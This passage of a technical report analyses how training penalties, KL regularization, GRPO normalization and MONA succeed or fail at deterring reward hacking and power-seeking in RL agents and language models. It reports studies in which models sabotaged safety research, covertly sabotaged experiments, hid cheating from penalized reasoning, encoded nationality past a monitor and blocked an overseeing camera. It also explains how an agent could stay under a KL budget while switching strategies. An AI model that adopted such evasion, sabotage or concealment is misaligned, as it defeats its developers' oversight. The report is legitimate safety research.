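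A second argument, and the strongest reason to expect learned penalties to work better than the arithmetic suggests, is that a trained policy may not behave like an optimal one. The claim that a route with q = 0 defeats every penalty assumes that the agent finds and uses that route. A network penalized for using passwords it found, other users' sessions and forged approvals may learn to avoid unauthorized access in general. It would then avoid a new kind of loophole even though no reward model would have flagged it. If training can teach this general avoidance, the penalty doesn't have to match the return advantage, and a modest penalty applied in many varied situations might do more than a huge one applied in a few.

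Some evidence suggests that models acquire general dispositions, but penalties may not be their main source. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a Gemini model that had only been pretrained on large amounts of text and trained it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Most of the safety-relevant properties they examined seemed to come from these two stages, not from reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and cautioned that the finding may not extend to other models or to later versions of Gemini.

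### A penalty for departing from a base model

Developers usually combine the reward model with a second penalty that doesn't mention harm at all. They keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the base model, and subtract points when the trained model's choices become less likely under the base model. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the penalty is

β · (ln π(token) − ln π₀(token))

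where π and π₀ are the probabilities under the trained model and the base model, and β sets the price. The expected sum over a text is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured in nats.

Korbak and colleagues explain why this penalty is needed even with a perfect reward model. Without it, the best policy would produce only the single highest-scoring text, over and over. With it, the optimal probability of a text x is

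π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy therefore keeps the base model's habits and shifts them toward higher scores. An entropy bonus has the same effect, except that it starts from equal probabilities instead of the base model's.

The KL penalty deters an act more strongly the less likely the base model was to do it. If the base model would use the password in one job out of 1,000, always using it adds ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. With β = 1, the acquisition penalty is 6.9 points, less than the return advantage of 9.4, and the formula predicts that the agent uses the password in 92 percent of jobs. Holding the rate to 1 percent requires a β of 4.1 at γ = 0.99 and 43 at γ = 0.999. But at β = 43, training would make an honest improvement worth 10 points only 1.26 times as likely relative to the alternatives, so the agent would learn little.

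If the base model gives an act a probability of exactly zero, the trained model can't take it without an infinite penalty. A base model that copied perfectly trustworthy people would therefore rule out anything those people would never do.

### The theorem of Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection fails when the base model only predicts what trusted people do. Suppose the trusted people never use stray passwords, but the base model gives the act a probability of 1 percent because its predictions are uncertain. The base model still imitates the people very closely, with a KL divergence from people to model of only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the base model exactly incurs no KL penalty, yet it uses the password in 1 percent of jobs. The KL divergence from agent to people is infinite, because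 the people never do this.

The theorem concerns an idealized base model, a Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable way in which the trusted people might behave, gives shorter computer programs more weight at the start, and updates the weights as it observes the people's actions. The agent maximizes a utility U over a long but finite future. Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now. For any value v below the best achievable, Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy achieves more than v while its total KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most

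d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The length of the episode doesn't appear in the bound.

For any program that describes how the trusted people might behave, there is a second program that behaves identently until E happens and then maximizes U. The second program is longer only by the instructions for recognizing E and maximizing U, so its initial weight is smaller by a fixed factor. Since E has never happened, past data cannot distinguish the two programs. The imitator must therefore assign a fixed share of its probability to the maximizing behavior, however long that behavior goes on. An agent that switches to maximizing U incurs a KL penalty for the switch and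 almost none afterwards.

This makes the KL penalty an acquisition penalty of limited size. Suppose the switch takes 100 bits, or 69 nats, and β is 0.1. The agent then loses 6.9 points in total. If the switch brings it 0.1 points per step, as the administrator rights do, it recovers the loss after 69 steps and has a net gain from then on. The same switch adds an average of 0.07 nats per token over 1,000 tokens but only 0.00007 over a million, so a developer who monitors that average might conclude that the agent in the longer job had stayed closer to the base model.

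More training data hardly helps, because it can rule out only programs whose trigger has already occurred. The relevant quantity is therefore the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training datasets.

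The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that nobody can run and that real language models only resemble. Its bound is useful only if the utility and the triggering event are simple to describe. The theorem shows that a policy with a small KL penalty exists, but not that training would find it. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on a separate premise, that near-maximal reward requires something like seizing control of the reward. If the agent's best strategy were to process invoices quickly, the theorem would still apply, but the policy would be harmless.

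### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the base model. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended at 256 tokens, and the agent didn't discount later rewards.

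They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token and couldn't find a setting that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became "swamped and ignored". When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful. They describe this as a tuning difficulty and give no systematic measurements, but it is what one would expect from the arithmetic of weighing a fixed penalty against a gain that accumulates.

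The agent was then trained with a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, either 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for many more replies. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish a pattern of silence. The base model then predicted more silence, so the penalty almost vanished. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it used nearly all its budget in the same way but succeeded less often. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons.

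When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation without raising the KL budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. The average penalty per token fell, but the behavior was no closer to the base model's. The researchers advise developers to track the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

In this experiment, an agent incurs a penalty once and benefits for the rest of the episode, which is the mechanism that matters for power. However, the experiment studied a rude teacher rather than a power-seeking agent, and it didn't test whether near-optimal strategies are usually simple.

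Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the base model. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. It uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true model is in the set, an act that the people would never take gets a probability of zero, which restores the ban on that act. The requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the approach might limit how far an agent can surpass people.

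### How far trained penalties reach

Experiments can test whether training produces a general disposition or only good behavior in familiar situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, including attempts to sabotage safety research. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training from human feedback, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools and worked through many steps.

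Penalties in conversations about passwords may therefore not affect what the office agent does when it finds one. More varied safety training did help in Anthropic's study, which suggests that the range of situations covered in training matters at least as much as the size of the penalty. The study also gives mixed evidence for a general disposition, because the model generalized broadly from cheating to sabotage but narrowly from safety training in chat to agentic work.

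Newer models still misbehave in such settings. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes test transcripts in which models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The lower rate could be due to penalties, better examples or tasks that are harder to cheat on. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for separating such causes by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

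Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a penalty that changed what a model wrote more than what it did. In a small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the 26 percent reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

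The effect may vary between developers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning. But the OpenAI research that Naru News summarizes found the same pattern in a different model. After researchers penalized its reasoning, the model still cheated, though less, and no longer mentioned it.

For this reason, Naru News reports, researchers urge developers not to penalize a model's reasoning heavily in training. If a penalty removes the useful evidence from the reasoning, reading it no longer raises the detection rate. The missed cases would also no longer be random, because they would be the ones the model had learned to leave out of its reasoning, and a larger penalty would not affect cases that go undetected.

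## How the training horizon changes the balance

An optimal policy takes every later reward into account, so the break-even penalties so far have had to match everything that power brings. A training algorithm has only a limited number of attempts from which to learn which earlier actions contributed to a later reward, a problem called credit assignment. If the algorithm never connects the faster invoice work with the office agent's earlier use of the password, a penalty well below 9.4 points can be enough to deter that use.

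### Which rewards an action gets credit for

The simplest method, Monte Carlo learning, waits until an episode ends and then credits each action with the discounted rewards that followed it. Rewards that would have come after the end don't count. Suppose developers train the office agent at γ = 0.99 in episodes of 50 steps. Taking the rights on the first step then gains only 3.35 points over honest work, so the original five-point penalty deters the agent. In episodes of 82 steps or more, the gain exceeds 5 points and the penalty is too small to deter it.

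After each step, temporal-difference learning moves its estimate of a state's value toward the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Over many updates, distant rewards gradually raise the estimates for earlier states. Some algorithms also add a value estimate at the point where an episode is cut off, to account for the rewards that would have followed. Once accurate, this estimate restores most of the long-run gain, so short episodes reduce the incentive to take power only if the algorithm omits the estimate.

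An immediate penalty has a head start over a gain that the algorithm must learn about in this way. Suppose the agent's value estimates all start at zero, each update corrects a tenth of the error, and the agent explores enough to update its estimates for work with and without the rights equally often. After n updates, the rights appear to be worth

9.9 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ) − 0.5

points. A five-point penalty outweighs this for the first 810 updates and is too small from then on. At γ = 0.999, a penalty of 50 points lasts for about 7,000 updates before the estimated gain overtakes it on the way to 99.4. If a penalty is below the break-even point, making it larger only prolongs the period in which it works. That period can still outlast training, especially if the agent stops trying the password after its first losses. A developer who tests the agent at that stage can't tell whether the penalty is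 large enough or the agent just hasn't learned what the rights are worth.

Delayed gains are also harder to detect because many other things affect the total. Suppose jobs vary so much in difficulty that the points from a 1,000-step job have a standard deviation of 200. Without discounting, the rights add 99.4 points. The algorithm would need about 33 jobs with the rights and 33 without before the difference in average points was twice its standard error. Bista lists trusting Monte Carlo estimates too early as a common mistake. Value estimates reduce this noise but introduce other errors while they are inaccurate.

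The penalty is easy to detect only if the algorithm uses the reward for the single step. If it uses only the total reward for the job, the five-point penalty is part of that noisy total, in which taking the rights produces a net gain of 94.4 points. Developers often train language models on such totals.

### One score for every token

In outcome-based training, developers score a finished attempt, for instance by running tests on the code a model has written. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *ReMaRL* (2026) sets out, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the software calculates an advantage for each one:

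A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage A compares an attempt's score, R, with the scores of the other attempts in its group. It is a different quantity from the return advantage of power. Every token in an attempt has the same A, and training makes those tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the teams of language models that *Dr. MAS* (2026) studies, the same A applies to the outputs of every model that took part.

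If a designer subtracts a penalty for using the password from the attempt's score, the penalty lowers the advantage of every token, including those that cleared invoices correctly. There is also no discounting within the attempt, so the tokens that took the rights get full credit for everything that came later.

In this example, the agent makes four attempts at the same 100-step job and takes the rights at the start in two of them. The table shows the advantages under penalties of different sizes.

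| Attempt | Invoices cleared | Takes the rights | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 12 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Yes | +1.21 | +1.39 | −0.45 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 58 | Yes | +0.73 | +0.28 | −1.34 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 52 | No | −0.73 | −0.28 | +1.34 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 50 | No | −1.21 | −1.39 | +0.45 | +1.00 |

Attempts in which the agent takes the rights clear eight more invoices on average, so the break-even penalty in this group is 8 points. Training still makes taking the rights more likely with a penalty of 5, but less likely with a penalty of 12. Raising the penalty to 1,000 hardly strengthens the deterrent in any one update, because dividing by the standard deviation limits the penalty's effect. The larger penalty also hides the difference between clearing 52 invoices and clearing 50.

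Now suppose the agent takes the rights in all four attempts and clears 62, 60, 58 and 56 invoices. The average is 59, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty of 12 lowers every score and the average by 12, so the advantages stay the same, as they would with a penalty of 12,000. The best attempt still has an advantage of +1.34, which also applies to the tokens that used the password.

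If all the attempts in a group score the same, the group has no effect on training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds no matter how many of the attempts were wrong, and the method in *StructReward* (2026) leaves such groups out of the update.

Every policy-gradient method has this flaw, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged. GRPO makes the cancellation exact within each group. An outcome penalty can only change behavior through a comparison between attempts that incur it and attempts that don't. If the agent takes the rights in half of its attempts, 87.5 percent of groups of four contain both kinds. If it takes them in 99 percent of attempts, or in 1 percent, only 3.9 percent of groups do. Using groups of eight raises that to 7.7 percent. Once an agent almost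 always behaves the same way, a larger penalty is therefore much less useful than getting it to try something else.

Other ways of combining scores can change the effect of a penalty's size. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each kind of reward separately within the group and then adds the results, which preserves more of the differences between attempts. In the mixed group above, any penalty, whether 0.01 points or 1,000, becomes −1 for the two attempts with the rights and +1 for the other two. Adding these to the advantages from invoices gives +0.21, −0.27, +0.27 and −0.21. The first attempt still has a positive advantage, and deducting more points would not change that. The designer would have to give the normalized penalty more weight. A penalty that all four attempts incur still cancels out.

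Developers can also give credit to individual steps. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes agents that operate mobile phones, adds a second term to the advantage that compares each step's reward with the rewards for the other steps in the same attempt. A penalty on the step that takes the rights then has an effect even if every attempt takes them. In a 100-step attempt with no other step rewards, the second term is −9.95 for the penalized step and +0.10 for each of the others, before weighting.

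A holding penalty would encourage this agent to use the password, even though this kind of penalty best deters an optimal policy at long horizons. If the penalty starts on the step after the agent takes the rights, the other 99 steps all incur it. The step on which the agent takes the rights is then the only one without a penalty, and its second term is +9.95.

### Longer tasks

When one undiscounted score covers the whole attempt, the gain from power grows with the attempt's length. The rights bring 9.4 points in a 100-step job and 99.4 in a 1,000-step job. This matters because agents now work on much longer tasks than they did a year or two ago.

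METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that this progress was becoming harder to measure.

The length of a task is the time it would take a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

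We can't infer the discount factor, the number of actions a model takes or the length of its training episodes from its time horizon. A model trained on short episodes, or given credit only for immediate results, might still complete a long task by taking one sensible step after another. Longer tasks leave more time for power to become useful, but the training algorithm determines whether acquiring it gets credit.

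### Shortening the horizon instead

The designer can shorten the agent's effective horizon to make power-seeking less worthwhile. Below six steps, the administrator rights aren't worth taking even without a penalty. But an agent that short-sighted also has no reason to do useful work whose benefits come later, such as sorting the invoices before it starts.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training gives each action credit only for its immediate reward rᴵ and for an overseer's approval rᴬ, which reflects how much the overseer expects the action to help later:

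choose the action with the highest rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. In the office, taking the rights earns nothing immediately, while clearing invoices earns 0.5 points per step. The agent therefore takes the rights only if the overseer's approval for doing so exceeds approval for ordinary work by more than 0.5 points. This threshold is the same whether the job lasts a week or ten years. An overseer who fails to see what the rights are good for does no harm, whereas in ordinary training an overlooked route to power is the most dangerous kind. But an overseer who recognizes that the rights will bring 9.9 points, and doesn't care how the agent got them, would recreate the incentive.

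MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return, with no single step sufficient alone. Taking a password and later benefiting from it is an example. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. The difference was that only ordinary reinforcement learning carried later rewards back to earlier steps.

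In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automatic grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made it easy to write code that passed. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

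In the second experiment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model rarely triggered the monitor but scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality made no difference.

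This experiment included a per-step penalty for mentioning nationality, but a mistake in one run showed that the penalty had little effect. The researchers got the sign wrong and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the ordinarily trained model still left it out and encoded it in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in two and earn 2 points instead of 1. Each step incurs a penalty of 0.01 points and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalties total at most 0.5 points and can't outweigh the extra point for a second box.

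In a box-pushing task, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the algorithm looked. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do this without learning to block the camera. The researchers also started training from a policy that already blocked the camera, and MONA removed the behavior.

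The results are clear, but the environments were built to bring out this contrast. The language-model episodes had only two steps, far fewer than an agent would take when working for hours.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find an optimal policy if the approval equaled the value of the future under optimal play. If the approval instead reflects what a human expert could achieve from the next state, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. The overseer's foresight limits what the agent can learn beyond that. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. An overseer who thought so would have withheld approval, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future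 systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, but don't recommend MONA for present systems.

MONA doesn't remove the incentive for unwanted behavior that earns reward within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each expected test and returns the stored answer. In the office, the agent might use the password, clear a blocked batch of invoices and earn the points, all in one action. The designer has to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but very capable agents can do a lot in one step. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

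The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by replacing the overseer's judgment with the result of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model. The trained model then learned to hint at nationality in ways that influenced the fixed copy. Similarly, if a manager waits a month, sees that invoices are moving faster and then approves of what the agent did at the start, the approval restores the long horizon.

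In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested what happens when a trained model supplies the approval. In the original data for the box-pushing task, a neural network trained in the ordinary way cheated by blocking the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes. Under MONA, it never did so and completed the task as intended in 99.9 percent of episodes. Heath replaced the ideal approval with two classifiers, one that predicted intended behavior and one that predicted cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task properly in only 11.9 percent of episodes. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so we still don't know whether learned approval would prevent cheating in an agent that can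 do the task well.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

This report has so far treated training as an imperfect search for the policy with the highest return, a view Turner disputes in a 2022 essay. He compares reward to a learning rate that varies from one experience to the next, because it determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the network just did. GRPO fits this description closely, since the advantage multiplies the update for each token and is never shown to the model. Nothing in the formula requires the trained model to want a high score or fear a penalty.

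On this view, training gives an agent habits, so the office agent may ignore the password even when the penalty is too small to outweigh the incentive to use it, or use it even when the penalty is large enough.

When a reward differs from what the designer wants, the policies with the highest return tend to differ from it too. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, expect this mismatch to show more as exploration, optimization and the networks themselves improve. Their loan experiment contains a small example. The ordinarily trained model first learned to exploit nationality in a way that needed little coordination between its two steps, then later in training found a better method that did require coordination. This shift from an immediate gain to a longer strategy is what one would expect if more training brings a policy closer to the optimum.

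These positions are largely compatible. Reinforcement can favor high-scoring behavior without making the network desire reward, so even if Turner is right, a penalty that is too small can still fail if the agent keeps exploring and training goes on long enough. In situations that training covers thoroughly, the inequality should become a better guide as methods improve. Turner's argument is stronger in situations that training never covered, where the penalty has never applied and the agent can rely only on its habits.

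Planning makes those situations harder to predict. A language model that has already learned what administrator rights do can work out that they would speed up a long job, even if its training episodes were always too short for it to benefit from taking them. If it has also learned to look for the fastest way to finish, it may act on that conclusion. MONA wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, but can't guarantee that the model has no such tendency from another source.

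## Results on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

Researchers can retrain a simulated robot hundreds of times with different penalties more easily than they can a large language model. Most measured comparisons of fixed and adaptive penalties therefore come from two collections of robot tasks, Safety Gym (OpenAI, 2019) and Safety-Gymnasium (Ji et al., 2023). Neither contains anything like an administrator password that would give an agent more power, but both show how well penalties work when a neural network learns by trial and error.

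### The tasks and the limit

In PointGoal, a typical navigation task, a small robot earns reward for approaching and reaching a goal, which then moves elsewhere. Driving through the hazards in its way doesn't stop the robot, but it adds to a separate cost. CarGoal is the same task with a car-like robot, and in PointButton and CarButton the robot has to press the right button. In locomotion tasks such as Ant and Hopper, legged robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost when they move too fast.

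An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. If each step in a hazard costs 1, the robot may spend an average of 2.5 percent of its steps in hazards. A robot that avoids hazards for 39 episodes and spends all of the fortieth in one also meets this limit.

Researchers usually start from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method that keeps each update small. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adaptive multiplier λ. At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) solves an approximate version of the constrained problem close to the current policy, without keeping a running multiplier.

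Early results raised doubts about CPO. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested their exact penalty method, P3O, in a task with a cost limit of 50. P3O earned 254 points at a cost of 46. PPO-Lagrangian earned 190 points at a cost of 28, leaving almost half the limit unused, and CPO earned 214 points but exceeded the limit with a cost of 58.

### A fixed weight on harder tasks

The simplest approach is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the reward. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every robot for 500 million steps and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They called a final policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. The table shows how many of the eight tasks each method solved safely.

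| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PPO with a fixed weight on cost | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The fixed weight did better than P3O at the easiest level and much worse at the other two. Higher levels of the goal task have smaller goals and more hazards. In another task, a spider-like robot has to keep one more leg off the ground at each level. Such changes alter how much reward the robot gives up by staying safe, so a weight that is large enough at one level can be too small at the next. P3O can adjust to these changes because it raises its coefficient while the robot exceeds the limit.

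These counts don't measure return, so a robot that never moved could count as safe. With only eight tasks, a difference of one or two means little. But the fall from seven safe tasks to two is large, and it happened even though the software measured every cost correctly. None of the seven safety methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested was best on all tasks.

### Return and cost

Belouadah and colleagues compared their method, CSPO, with eleven others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used five seeds, 10 million training steps and a cost limit of 25. The table shows return near the end of training, with cost in parentheses. Each figure is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

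| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian (adaptive λ) | 21.8 (22.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 607 (22.6) |
| CPPO-PID (λ with damping) | 6.4 (25.1) | 6.2 (24.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| CPO | 22.6 (26.9) | 26.7 (27.4) | 1,639 (28.1) |
| IPO (log barrier, fixed weight) | 23.4 (27.5) | 27.4 (27.1) | 186 (27.1) |
| EPO (learned penalty on the excess) | 20.2 (24.6) | 25.1 (25.2) | 1,340 (12.1) |
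| CSPO (adaptive λ plus a correction) | 23.8 (23.7) | 27.1 (24.0) | 1,692 (7.1) |

CPO and the fixed log barrier exceeded the limit on all three tasks. In theory, a log barrier should stop the robot short of the limit, but the method needs a policy that starts within the limit, and its updates rely on estimates of how close the policy is to it. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on five of the nine tasks and CSPO on all nine. On HalfCheetah, however, CSPO scored about 2,008 points, while another method scored 2,871 and also stayed within the limit.

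Results for the same method can vary widely between papers. In the 2025 comparison by Milosevic and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian earned 9.4 points on PointGoal, less than half of what Belouadah and colleagues measured, even though the limit, number of seeds and length of training were the same. The two groups summarized their runs differently and may have used different settings for λ, which can matter a lot. A new method's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian may therefore partly reflect how carefully someone tuned PPO-Lagrangian.

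Milosevic and colleagues tested their exact penalty method on eight tasks with a coefficient of 30. It kept cost within the limit on six. Its cost exceeded the limit on PointGoal (37.9) and was more than twice the limit on CarButton (53.4). It also earned the highest return on both of these tasks, so it was gaining reward by breaking the limit. The coefficient of an exact penalty has to exceed the task's multiplier, and 30 may have been too small for these two tasks, although imperfect training could have had the same effect.

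A safety margin can help with small violations. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tries budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25 for each task and keeps the best-performing policy whose expected cost is below 25 with 95 percent confidence. Its gains over older methods are larger on the navigation tasks than on the speed-limit tasks.

### Violations during training

A policy that ends training within the cost limit may have exceeded it many times during training. Belouadah and colleagues divided each run into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was above the limit in about 112 epochs and CSPO's in about 66. PPO-Lagrangian took an average of 7.1 epochs, or 142,000 steps, to get back below the limit, compared with 3.1 epochs for CSPO. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit more often on CarButton, in 214 epochs compared with 116 for CSPO, but on PointButton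 CSPO exceeded it in 104 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 83.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel traced the delay to the usual update of λ. In their example, the swings in λ lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the swings in cost. Their PID controller works like a PI controller but also responds to how fast the cost is changing. It damped the swings and kept the robot within its limit.

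Damping can reduce performance. On PointGoal, the damped method earned only 6.4 points in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison and 6.1 in Milosevic and colleagues'. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that includes the basic and damped updates as special cases, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

Current comparisons still show these problems. *SteinGate* (2026) finds that two Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit for sustained periods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Methods that include the remaining budget in the state exceeded the limit by less, but still did so frequently.

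Whether violations during training matter depends on where the agent trains. Milosevic and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, where the agent must respect the limit throughout training, from safe convergence, where only the final policy must. A simulated robot can drive through a hazard thousands of times without harm. An office agent can likewise misuse fake passwords in a sandbox without harm, but its violations could cause harm if it continues to learn in the company's real systems.

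### Choosing λ

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new task from recent experience without further training. To choose a fixed penalty weight, the researchers test eight values from 0.3 to 1,000. They rule out the first value at which the average return falls to 75 percent or less of the return with no penalty, along with every larger value. From the rest, they discard any that clearly reduce the return and choose the one with the fewest violations. This gives a weight of 1 in PointGoal and 0.3 in DarkRoom, a simpler environment.

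That second rule is reasonable if the robot can avoid hazards without earning much less, but it would fail for penalties on acquiring power. At γ = 0.99, the office agent earns 59.4 points if it takes the administrator rights and 50 if it doesn't, so any penalty that stops it from taking them reduces its return by 16 percent. With enough runs to measure this drop reliably, the rule would discard every effective penalty and keep one that lets the agent take the rights.

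The right weight can also differ widely between tasks. When Thomas and colleagues tuned one Lagrangian method for four simulated robots, they tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for its main safety setting. The best value was 1,000 for two robots and 1 for the other two. For a method that subtracts a weighted estimate of risk from the reward, the best weight was 10 for three robots and 1 for the fourth.

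Adaptive methods reduce this problem but don't remove it, because someone still has to choose where λ starts and how fast it changes. Belouadah and colleagues varied both. PPO-Lagrangian often became too cautious when λ started high, and exceeded the limit for long periods or oscillated when λ started low. CSPO was less sensitive, though it also stayed too cautious when λ started at 0.1. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) found that fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to large violations, while a learned multiplier had the lowest violation rate.

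### Penalties calculated from rewards and values

Two older experiments tested penalties calculated with a formula instead of found by search. In the first version of their paper, Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty from the range of the agent's own value estimates. They first used a small grid where the agent gains 1 point at the goal, loses 0.1 points per step and slips a quarter of the time. When they tried fixed penalties of up to 5 points for falling into lava, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones lengthened training. The penalty the agent calculated gave a good balance between safety and training time, and it grew when they made the agent slip more often.

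They then made PointGoal harder by ending the episode, with a reward of −1, whenever the robot hit a hazard. An episode could then contain at most one collision, so the usual limit of 25 would have had no effect, and they set it to zero for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian applies an adaptive multiplier to TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. Over ten seeds, both methods and plain TRPO learned risky routes that collected reward quickly but often ended in a collision. With the calculated penalty, TRPO failed far less often but earned less, partly because the robot took longer routes.

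Plain TRPO already had a fixed penalty of 1 point in this task, in addition to the reward it lost when the episode ended. The experiment shows that 1 point was too small and that a penalty based on the agent's value estimates was more useful. To set the penalty, the theorem behind the method also divides by how much control the agent has over the outcome. The software leaves out that division and relies on the penalty growing after accidents, so the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem.

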